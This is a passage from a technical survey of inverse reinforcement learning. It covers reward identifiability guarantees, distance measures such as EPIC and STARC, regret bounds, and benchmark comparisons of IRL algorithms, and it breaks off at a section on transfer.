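| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the true ranking of all policies (Skalse and Abate) | Unlimited data; a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator; known environment | The true reward for each step, or the right ranking in another environment |
| Recovers the set of optimal policies (Skalse and Abate) | Unlimited data; a demonstrator who takes every optimal action and no others | The ranking of any other policies |
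| Recovers the reward up to a constant (Cao and colleagues; Rolland and colleagues) | Unlimited data from two tasks that pass the rank test; known $\alpha$; the same state-action reward in both | Any such result when part of the state is beyond the agent's influence |
| Removes the ambiguity that a single task leaves, using few tasks (Amin and Singh) | An optimal agent; an experimenter free to design environments | The scale of the reward, or full identification when the choice of tasks is limited |
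| Estimates the whole feasible reward set to within $\epsilon$ (Metelli and colleagues) | An optimal demonstrator; a simulator that the learner can query anywhere | Which reward in the set is the true one |
| Finds a reward that makes the observed policy optimal (Komanduru and Honorio) | State-only reward; a policy that beats every deviation by a clear margin | That this reward resembles the true one |
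| Squared error in the weights falls as $1/n$ (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | Known features; access to the environment; every change in the weights affects behaviour | The true weights if the demonstrator doesn't fit the model |
| Converges to a canonical reward at a known rate (Belomestny and colleagues) | A maximum causal entropy demonstrator; smooth soft Q-values; a long record of behaviour | That the canonical reward is the true one |
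| Finds the compatible reward with the fewest changes over time (Shehab and colleagues) | A known maximum causal entropy policy and known environment | That the demonstrator's aims really changed so rarely |
| Performs within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator (Abbeel and Ng) | True reward is a weighted sum of known features; same environment; closely matched feature totals | Anything about the true weights |

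## How can one tell whether a learned reward is correct?

To test the guarantees in an experiment, researchers need to measure how close a learned reward function is to the true one. The obvious candidate is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of rewards.

This score fails in the four-state world. The original reward is 1 for going left and 0 for everything else. The shaped reward adds 9 for entering R and −10 for leaving it, so it is √(9² + 10²) ≈ 13.5 from the original, but it leads to the same behaviour. Swapping the original rewards for left and right moves the function only √2 ≈ 1.4, but makes an optimal agent go the wrong way. Scale causes similar problems. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far without changing how it ranks policies,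 while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

### Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces

An alternative is to compare policies. Counting the states in which two policies differ doesn't work well either, Arora and Doshi argue, because one wrong action can ruin a task. An agent that goes right at A behaves like the demonstrator everywhere else and still loses all the reward. They recommend the inverse learning error (ILE), which measures lost value:

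$$\text{ILE} = \lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \rVert_p$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. Each $V$ lists the value of every state under the true reward. With $p = 1$, the norm sums the losses over all states. The ILE is 0 for the shaped reward and 1 for the swapped reward.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the maximum ILE depends on the task, so an error of 50 may be small in one environment and disastrous in another. The ILE can also depend on how the software breaks ties. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so in the four-state world its ILE is 0 or 1 depending on which policy the software picks.

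In larger tasks, researchers usually train a new agent on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. Writing $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, the loss, or regret, is

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

where $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{\hat R}$ are the policies trained on the true and learned rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe two ways in which this retraining test can mislead. A good reward fails if the training algorithm can't optimise it. A bad reward passes if its faults don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a driver values three roads at 2, 1 and 0, and the learned reward gives them 2, 0 and 1. The retrained agent takes the best road and scores perfectly. If that road closes, the agent takes the worst one.

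The agent also has to be trained from scratch on the finished reward. Some IRL algorithms train an imitator alongside the reward, and that imitator can perform well even when a new agent trained on the same reward does badly.

### Correlating returns

Researchers can avoid retraining by computing the returns of many recorded trajectories under both rewards and measuring the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of returns. Gleave and colleagues convert $\rho$ into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for perfect positive correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation.

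If every trajectory starts in the same state, potential shaping shifts all the returns equally and the correlation stays the same. If the starting states vary, the correlation can change. For example, suppose that in the four-state world one trajectory goes left from A, one goes right from A, one starts in L and one starts in R. Their original returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their shaped returns are 1, 0, 0 and −10, because the last trajectory includes the penalty for leaving R but not the bonus for entering it. The correlation drops to 0.42, although the two rewards imply identical behaviour. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can bring this distance close to 0 or close to 1, whatever the original rewards were.

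### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping before it computes a correlation. It replaces each reward with a canonical version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The experimenter chooses the distributions of these states and actions. Raising the potential of $s'$ raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so the potential cancels. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions.

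Because EPIC draws $s$ and $s'$ independently, it uses rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump from L to R. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because a learned reward may have arbitrary values on transitions outside its training data. The shaped reward's EPIC distance from the original is 0 if the shaping also covers impossible transitions. If the reward is correctly shaped on the four possible transitions but zero elsewhere, the distance is 0.69 when all states are equally likely. That is not far below the 0.80 for the swapped reward, which reverses the behaviour. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions deliberately, because some may become possible after deployment.

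EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function for a maze, called Mirage, that was identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a remote spot. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Yet Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.0001 over transitions from an expert's trajectories and 0.017 over transitions from random exploration. It was 0.40 over a mixture of the two, the only one of the three sets with enough visits to the remote spot to reveal the problem.

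### STARC and what its bounds guarantee

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances defined for a particular environment. The standard version takes three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length, $c(R)$.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes differences of scale.
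3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac12\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

In the four-state world, the first step turns both the original and the shaped reward into 0.28 for entering L, −0.28 for entering R, 0.25 for leaving L and −0.25 for leaving R. It turns the swapped reward into the same values with opposite signs. The STARC distance from the original is therefore 0 for the shaped reward and 1 for the swapped one.

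A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives all policies the same value is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. Two unrelated rewards, whose canonical versions are at right angles, are √½ ≈ 0.71 apart by the formula, although *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the figure as about 0.5.

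Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, and someone switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ for that reason. The loss under the true reward is at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \leq U\left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right) d$$

where the constant $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. For the lower bound, some such switch always loses at least $L$ times the same range times $d$, for another constant $L$. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The constants matter in practice, since without them nobody can read a distance of 0.1 as a loss of 10%.

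These bounds cover every pair of policies, so STARC is stricter than a retraining test. In the three-road example above, the learned reward ranks the best road first but swaps the other two. Its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.5, the same as for a reward that values all three roads equally.

The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward gives only an upper bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimal for the learned reward has regret of at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$ under the true reward $R$, where $K$ is larger when the chosen transitions represent the agent's behaviour poorly. Even in a world with four states and two actions, with all transitions equally likely and $\gamma = 0.9$, $16K/(1-\gamma)$ can be as high as 5,120, so the bound is informative only when the distance is tiny.

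Skalse and colleagues object that this bound also measures the loss against the wrong quantity. Suppose a driver gets a reward of 1,000 for a journey whichever route they take, and the choice of route adds at most 1. Taking the worst route loses everything the choice could affect, but a loss of 1 looks negligible beside a reward of 1,000. EPIC has no lower bound because it doesn't remove S'-redistribution. Using S'-redistribution alone, Skalse and Abate can construct two rewards that rank policies identically but have an EPIC distance as close to 1 as they like.

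EPIC's upper bound, however, holds for any transition probabilities, while a STARC distance applies to one environment and has to be recomputed for another. Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance could have a lower bound in every environment, because if actions have no effect, no reward leads to any loss.

Skalse and colleagues also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. DARD is the alternative from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, which uses the environment's real transitions. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate STARC from samples. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but the individual values were unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 instead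 of 0 for a purely shaped reward, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the negated reward.

### Small errors that lead to large losses

Many reward-learning methods report an average error over the data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every transition. But they also proved that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward with that error to lead an optimised agent to high regret. This happens when optimisation takes the agent to transitions that are rare in the data.

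Suppose a fraction $p$ of the choices recorded at A go right, and the learned reward is perfect except that it gives slightly more than 1 for going right, instead of 0. Its average error at A is only just above $p$, yet an agent optimised for it always goes right and gets none of the true reward. With $p$ = 0.001, an average error of about 0.001 is enough to cause this. If the average error at A is below $p$ and the later rewards are correct, the agent still goes left. Whether an error is small enough therefore depends on how rare the mistake is in the data.

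Skilled demonstrators make this problem worse. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ goes right on 27% of trips, but one with $\beta = 7$ goes right on only about one trip in 1,100.

Two papers on reward learning quantify how regret depends on coverage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which concerns language models, bounds regret using the error on the training data and a coverage factor. When rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that every learning method has regret of at least order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ for some true reward, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward error and $C$ limits how poor the coverage may be. If coverage is a hundred times worse, the error must be a hundred times smaller to keep this bound the same.

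Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the effect in language models. They trained ten reward models on human preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. A model's accuracy was the share of test pairs in which it scored the right response higher. The rank correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from its starting point. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality. These rewards were learned from stated preferences instead of demonstrations, but optimisation moves the policy away from the data in the same way.

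### Scoring without the true reward

Every measure so far requires the true reward. The table compares these measures on the two altered rewards from the four-state world. It also includes a score that requires only behaviour, the average log-probability of new choices by a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$.

| Measure | Shaped reward (same behaviour) | Swapped reward (opposite behaviour) | Needs the true reward? |
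|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 13.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Inverse learning error | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Regret after retraining | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Correlation of returns | 1, or 0.42 with varied starts | −1 from a fixed start | Yes |
| EPIC distance | 0, or 0.69 with zeros on impossible transitions | 0.80 | Yes |
| STARC distance | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.58, the same as the true reward | −1.04 | No |

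When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest either using a proxy reward learned from a much larger set of human data, or learning rewards by several methods and putting more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a behavioural model, because they will also share that model's errors.

Otherwise, researchers can only score predictions of behaviour. They withhold some demonstrations, compute the policy that the learned reward implies, and measure how well it predicts the withheld choices. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this for taxi trips in Porto, with 13,551 routes for training and 5,808 for testing. It scores predicted routes by the percentage of their length that matches the real route, and by the distance between the two routes' feature totals, such as kilometres on toll roads.

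Scoring only the route a model thinks most likely ignores the probability it gave that route, which log-likelihood takes into account. If a driver takes route A on 73% of trips and route B on the rest, a model that gives A a 51% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance both predict A every time and are right on 73% of trips. Their average log-likelihoods per trip are −0.68 and −1.25, compared with −0.58 for a model that gives A the correct 73% chance.

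A poor score on plenty of new data shows that at least one of the reward, the behavioural model and the assumed environment is wrong, but not which. A good score shows that the three together predict behaviour under the test conditions. It can't distinguish between rewards that imply the same policy, such as a maximum causal entropy demonstrator's true reward and one that merely restates the policy.

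A good score may not even establish how the demonstrator ranks the options. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models both fit the driver's behaviour at the parking-space junction perfectly, but only one of them implies that the spaces on the right are worth more. Observing more trips through the same junction would not show which model is right, because each trip has the same probability under both.

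Accurate prediction implies an accurate reward if the observer adds assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the free state values with a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Errors in the estimated policy then cause bounded errors in the reward. The bound is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and by factors that grow as coverage worsens. The normalisation is an assumption about what the demonstrator values, and it can't be tested on the withheld demonstrations.

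## Do the algorithms recover the reward in simulated benchmarks?

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true reward before generating any behaviour, and so can check whether a learned reward is the true one, which isn't possible with withheld demonstrations alone.

### More demonstrations, smaller errors

In theory, a learned reward should improve with more demonstrations. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this on three small tasks with 10, 16 and 500 states. For each task, the experimenters computed an optimal policy, sampled increasingly large sets of demonstrations, and learned a reward from each set. They repeated every experiment 50 times. The inverse learning error, which measures the value lost by following the learned reward, fell in all three tasks as the number of demonstrations grew.

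In one task, FrozenLake, the error levelled off above zero. The agent has to cross slippery ice, and even an optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When the experimenters removed the failed episodes from the demonstrations, the error fell to zero.

This is odd, because deleting the unlucky episodes makes the record of the demonstrator's behaviour less accurate. The likely reason is that the algorithm uses the original maximum entropy model from 2008, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories:

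$$P(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the contribution of chance and $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. Under this formula, a demonstrator who strongly prefers the goal slips in favorable directions more often than the ice's actual probabilities allow. Falls in the data then count as evidence that the demonstrator doesn't mind falling very much.

In the same experiments, the error depended heavily on how the algorithm calculated the expected number of visits to each state. All three algorithms fit the same model, but the ones published in 2008 and 2010 approximate this number, while the newer one computes it exactly. With 50 unfiltered FrozenLake demonstrations, the older algorithms had errors of 634 and 597, and the exact one had an error of 55.

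### Recovering known costs

EconIRL's *Simulation Studies*, which document the tests of an open-source library, compare IRL algorithms with economists' methods for the same problem. Each study generates choices from a known model and reports what the methods recover.

EconIRL's *Bus engine replacement* (2026) uses a classic economics problem in which an operator decides each period whether to keep a bus engine, at a running cost of 0.01 for each step of accumulated mileage, or replace it at a cost of 2. The data cover 500 buses for 80 periods, and the study repeats the experiment three times. The operator's choices vary because of random "taste shocks", whose distribution makes the demonstrator follow exactly the maximum causal entropy policy with $\alpha = 1$.

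Maximum causal entropy IRL recovered costs of 0.012 and 2.011. The economists' nested fixed-point method (NFXP), which solves the decision problem for each candidate reward and picks the one that makes the choices most likely, gave the same estimates to three decimal places.

The other IRL algorithms did worse. Trajectory-based maximum entropy IRL estimated the running cost at −0.006, which would mean the operator slightly prefers worn engines. IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values and derives the reward from them, estimated it at −0.016. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrator from an imitator, got the sign right, but its estimate of 0.020 was double the true value.

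A neural-network version of maximum causal entropy IRL gave the most misleading result. Its policy was almost as accurate as the ordinary version's. The total variation distance between its choice probabilities and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.009, compared with 0.008. But EconIRL lists its recovered costs as −0.082 for running and 0.568 for replacement. Solving the problem again with the recovered reward lost 3.3 units of welfare, more than the cost of one and a half new engines, compared with 0.0007 for the ordinary version.

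A calculation shows that those two costs can't have produced the accurate policy. At zero mileage, keeping and replacing the engine lead to the same future, so only the replacement cost affects the choice. A cost of 2 implies that the operator replaces the engine 12% of the time, and a cost of 0.568 implies 36%. The network must have learned a reward that the two numbers don't capture. This is probably due to the ambiguity described by the theorems. A network can fit the choices perfectly with a shaped reward, but summarising that reward as two costs gives the wrong answer. An algorithm that starts with only the two costs can't shape the reward in this way.

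Even in a very easy problem, an algorithm can match behaviour closely and still get the reward wrong. EconIRL's *Abstract MDP 1* (2026) uses a problem with 8 states and true reward weights of −0.144 and 0.787. AIRL's policy was within 0.032 of the true choice probabilities, but it estimated the weights as 0.147 and 0.522, so the first had the wrong sign. The study used untuned default settings.

### The same model can give different answers

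When rewards are weighted sums of features, maximum causal entropy IRL and NFXP fit the same model, so they should agree. They do in three larger EconIRL studies: *Route choice on a synthetic road network* (2026), *Fleet maintenance (multi-component bus engine replacement)* and *Abstract MDP 2* (2026). They do not agree in EconIRL's *High-dimensional route choice on a synthetic road network*. In the road networks, travellers care about the length of each road, the amenities at its end and the remaining distance to a destination.

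| Task | States | True weights | Maximum causal entropy IRL | NFXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random problem | 8 | −0.144, 0.787 | −0.154, 0.797 | Same |
| Bus engine | 20 | 0.010, 2.000 | 0.012, 2.011 | Same |
| Small road network | 25 | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.024, 0.495, 0.990 | Same |
| Large road network | 150 | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | −0.055, 0.465, 0.746 | 1.072, 0.513, 0.963 |
| Bus fleet | 216 | 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.917, 1.090, 0.408 | Same |
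| Larger random problem | 300 | 0.386, −1.599, 0.132 | 0.431, −1.614, 0.107 | Same |

Most of these studies ran only two or three repetitions. The experiment on the small road network ran 30, so it best shows the sampling error. With the correct model and 7,000 observed choices per repetition, the estimated weight on road length still had a standard deviation of 0.14 around a true value of 1.

In the large network, maximum causal entropy IRL gave road length a weight close to zero. NFXP recovered the weight from the same choices, so the choices contain enough information to identify it, and the error must come from the search for the best weights. The software's convergence indicator doesn't help detect this error, because it signaled failure in both runs on the large network but also in 28 of the 30 runs on the small one, where the estimates were good.

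The large network also shows that the reward with the best predictions isn't always the most useful. EconIRL includes a method that models travellers as planning fully for only three steps and then using an approximation that takes less computation. Its choice probabilities were a distance of 0.064 from the true ones, compared with 0.036 for maximum causal entropy IRL. But it estimated the weight on road length at 0.947, and acting on its reward lost less than half as much welfare as acting on the reward from maximum causal entropy IRL.

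Most IRL algorithms failed even to match behaviour in EconIRL's *Gridworld navigation* (2026). An agent travels from one corner of an 8 by 8 grid to a goal in the opposite corner, and the data contain 500 trips of 20 steps each. NFXP came within 0.0004 of the true choice probabilities. Maximum causal entropy IRL was 0.36 away, and AIRL and IQ-Learn were both 0.62 away. f-IRL, which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, came within 0.05. It was the only IRL algorithm to beat behaviour cloning, which was 0.13 away.

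EconIRL points to poor identification. The reward contains a penalty for each step, a bonus for reaching the goal and a small term for distance from the goal. The data can't separate the step penalty from the goal bonus. By the study's formula, raising the step term by 1 and the bonus by 0.95 adds 20 to the return of every path, which leaves all choices unchanged. The study also says that the step and distance terms cancel out of every choice because they have the same value for every action in a cell. That overstates the problem, because these terms still affect how attractive the next cell is.

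But the lack of identification alone can't explain the bad predictions, because changes to the reward that don't affect choices can't make predictions worse. NFXP used the same features and data. The failure was numerical. EconIRL notes that gradient ascent in maximum causal entropy IRL can drift along the unidentified directions, and that the policy collapsed in one of the three runs.

*Abstract MDP 2* isolates the ambiguity by making one feature exactly twice another. The economists' methods came within 0.0032 of the true choice probabilities in this task, but none of them could have recovered the two features' weights separately.

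### Tasks that isolate one fault

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built ten small tasks, most of which test a single weakness. They ran common algorithms on each task with 15 random seeds, using published code and mostly default settings. The experts were optimal or scripted programs, and each algorithm received as many expert steps as it used in training. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to the expert.

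RiskyPath tests how an algorithm handles chance. From the start state, a safe route reaches the goal in two steps. A risky action reaches it in one step half the time, and otherwise leads to a state with a reward of −100. The goal pays 1 for every step the agent spends there, so the risky action earns one more point than the safe route when it succeeds. The expert always takes the safe route.

The trajectory-based maximum entropy model instead predicts that a demonstrator with the true reward would usually gamble and win. The extra point multiplies the weight of the lucky trajectory by $e \approx 2.7$ and the 50% chance of success halves it, so the model makes the lucky gamble about 1.4 times as probable as the safe route. It gives the disastrous outcome almost no probability. The algorithm can therefore explain the expert's caution only by moving away from the true reward. As expected, maximum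 entropy IRL scored poorly on RiskyPath, while maximum causal entropy IRL, which doesn't treat chance outcomes as the demonstrator's choice, scored well.

The two EarlyTerm tasks test what happens when an agent can end an episode early. Each step earns a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue for as long as possible, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop as soon as it can. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from the imitator and rewards the imitator when the classifier mistakes it for the expert. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse.

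This happens because many implementations give the end of an episode a value of zero. If the learned reward is positive everywhere, continuing is then always better than stopping, and if it is negative everywhere, stopping is always better. The sign can depend on the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward. For an output $D$ between 0 and 1, $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and $\log D$ is always negative.

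In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping and doesn't change the optimal behaviour. When the agent can choose to stop, the constant determines whether it should. Programmers who assume the constant has no effect in such a task can accidentally build the correct behaviour into the code. This also matters in larger benchmarks such as the simulated robot tasks Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls. An algorithm biased towards long episodes has an advantage in these tasks that it didn't learn from the demonstrations.

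The results on Parabola, where an agent moves sideways at constant speed and has to adjust its height to follow a randomly chosen curve, also depended on the implementation. One implementation of AIRL came close to the expert, and another did worse than random. The second beat a version of the first on a task of walking to a goal on a large grid, so it wasn't simply broken.

In InitShift, the expert starts at the top of a small tree with four endpoints and always turns right twice to reach the best one. The learner starts on the left branch, which the expert never visits, and has to choose between endpoints worth 1 and −1. The demonstrations contain no information about which is better, so better code can't remove this limit. Algorithms that reward particular actions did worse than random because they learned that turning right is good, and on the left branch turning right leads to the −1.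 Algorithms whose reward depends only on the state scored close to random.

Freire and colleagues scored the policy each algorithm produced, not a new agent trained on the final learned reward, so a high score is evidence only of good imitation.

### Simulated robots

For simulated robots, researchers either compare learned and true rewards on a sample of behaviour or use the retraining test. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) took the first approach and reported a high positive correlation on standard benchmarks. The method avoids adversarial training by learning soft Q-values directly. It also adds a penalty, for example on large rewards, to select one of the many reward functions compatible with the demonstrations.

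As with the Mirage reward, a good score can depend on which behaviour the researchers sample. Suppose three recorded trajectories have true returns of 8, 9 and 10, and the learned reward matches those returns, so the correlation is 1. If we add a trajectory of a kind the demonstrator never produced, with a true return of −5 and a learned return of 20, the correlation drops to −0.97.

Episodes that can end early create another problem. A constant reward of 1 per step gives higher returns to longer episodes. If a robot earns true reward by moving forward until it falls, longer episodes usually have higher true returns too. The two returns can then be strongly correlated even though the constant reward gives the robot no reason to move.

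Training a new agent is a harder test, and some adversarial methods can't pass it even in principle. In GAIL, the ideal classifier's output for a state and action is

$$D = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are how often the expert and the imitator produce that combination. When the imitation is perfect, the two frequencies are equal and $D$ is ½ everywhere. The final reward is then the same for all behaviour, so a new agent can learn nothing from it. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, observe that users of such methods discard the reward after training.

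Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to learn a fixed reward that could train a new agent from scratch to match the expert. The algorithm compares how often the expert and the current agent visit each state, and raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits relatively more often. To test this, they learned rewards from a single expert trajectory in simulated locomotion tasks, trained new agents to convergence on those rewards, and scored the agents with the true reward. They also tested AIRL, which had imitated the expert poorly even after what they called "tremendous tuning" and a switch from its original training algorithm to a newer one.

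f-IRL comes with a guarantee of recovering the reward up to a constant when the true reward depends only on the state. EconIRL's *Simulation Study* shows what can happen otherwise. In a task where the reward depends on the action, f-IRL returned a completely flat reward. Every state and action had the same value, as in the converged GAIL classifier.

### A 2026 comparison of nine methods

The direct comparison of rewards in Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, covers more methods. Their own method, LFIRL, leaves out the repeated policy training that takes up most of the computation in ordinary IRL. It works in three stages:

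1. Train a diffusion model to imitate the demonstrator. Such a model turns random noise into actions step by step, and it learns how a small change to an action would make the action more or less typical of the demonstrator. For a maximum entropy demonstrator, this also reveals how the change affects the soft Q-value.
2. Choose the missing offset $b(s)$ in each state. The first stage shows only how Q-values differ between actions in the same state, so any number could be added to all of them.
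3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value, which leaves the reward.

The demonstrations don't determine the offset, because it is the free number per state in the identifiability theorems and changing it is potential shaping. LFIRL uses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and sets the value of terminal states to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested nine methods on three mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They compared each method's learned reward with the true reward on the same states and actions, and averaged all results over five runs. The table shows the average over the six tasks.

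| Method | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ValueDICE | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 |

All the methods partly recovered the true reward, but none came close to matching it. Even LFIRL's average linear correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in the true reward unexplained. The kitchen task was the hardest for most methods, with linear correlations of 0.67 for LFIRL, 0.34 for IQ-Learn and 0.24 for CLARE. IQ-Learn did much worse than the 2021 report suggested, although the tasks were different.

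These correlations can also understate how well a method recovered the reward, because they don't remove potential shaping. In the four-state world, the original and shaped rewards imply identical behaviour, but their correlation over the four possible transitions is only 0.09. Part of LFIRL's lead may therefore come from offsets that resemble those of the true reward, and some of the other methods' shortfall may come from shaping that doesn't affect behaviour.

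In the retraining test, Chen and colleagues trained new agents on the learned rewards in the mazes and the kitchen. LFIRL had the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings, and it trained two to three times as fast as the fastest competitor on most tasks. Its performance fell with half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

When Chen and colleagues removed the offset stage, performance dropped across the tasks. In theory, shaping shouldn't affect an agent that can optimise any reward perfectly in a task that never ends. But real training algorithms learn more easily from some shaped rewards than from others. A wrong offset in a final state can also make ending an episode look good or bad, as in EarlyTerm.

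The quality of the recovered rewards also depended on the choice of generative model. LFIRL's derivation works with any model that can be used to determine how changes to an action affect its probability. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with flow matching, a related technique, and trained it for the same number of passes over the data, the recovered rewards were worse.

### What the benchmarks guarantee in advance

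The theorems assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. EconIRL's studies satisfy this assumption exactly for maximum causal entropy IRL. The simulated demonstrators choose actions with the kind of randomness that the algorithm assumes, on a known scale, and the learner knows their discount factor. The true reward is also an exact weighted sum of the features given to the learner, and the algorithms that need transition probabilities receive them.

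Other benchmarks meet the assumption less exactly. The demonstrators in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and in most of DERAIL's tasks are optimal, which fits Ng and Russell's original model better than the maximum entropy models that many of the algorithms use. Ni and colleagues trained their experts with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus entropy, so they should roughly fit the maximum causal entropy model.

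Each of these demonstrators pursues one fixed reward, which the experimenter defined using only the states and actions that the learner observes. The learner can also practise in the demonstrator's environment or is given an accurate description of it.

The theorems about unlimited data require the demonstrator's policy in every state, but the gridworld trips rarely leave the route to the goal, and InitShift starts the learner in states the expert never visited. The benchmarks also don't provide the second discount factor or second environment that Cao and colleagues use to identify a general reward. In EconIRL's studies, a short list of correct features made it possible for some estimates to match the true weights.

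## Does the learned reward still work when the environment changes?

The hardest practical test of whether an algorithm has recovered the reward is transfer, which means using the learned reward to train an agent in a different environment. A policy copied from the demonstrator can do well in the original environment but may be useless in a new one. The learned reward helps in the new environment only if it captures the demonstrator's goal and not just the behavior that achieved it in the original.

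The four-state world shows how transfer can fail. The original reward is given only for going left. The shaped reward adds 9 for entering R and −10 for leaving it, which does not change the behaviour. Now suppose someone closes the exit from R, so an agent that enters R stays there for ever. No demonstrator stayed in R, so the learner has no data about staying. If it assigns staying a reward of zero, going right yields 9 under the shaped reward and going left yields 1. An agent trained on the shaped reward then goes right and gets none of the true reward.

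The shaping causes this failure only because the learner left out the shaping term for the new step. If the same formula also covered that step, the reward for staying in R would be 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 each time. The discounted total of those rewards is −9, which cancels the 9 for entering, so the agent would correctly go left. But a learner can't work out the shaping term for a step that never appears in its data.

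### When transfer is guaranteed

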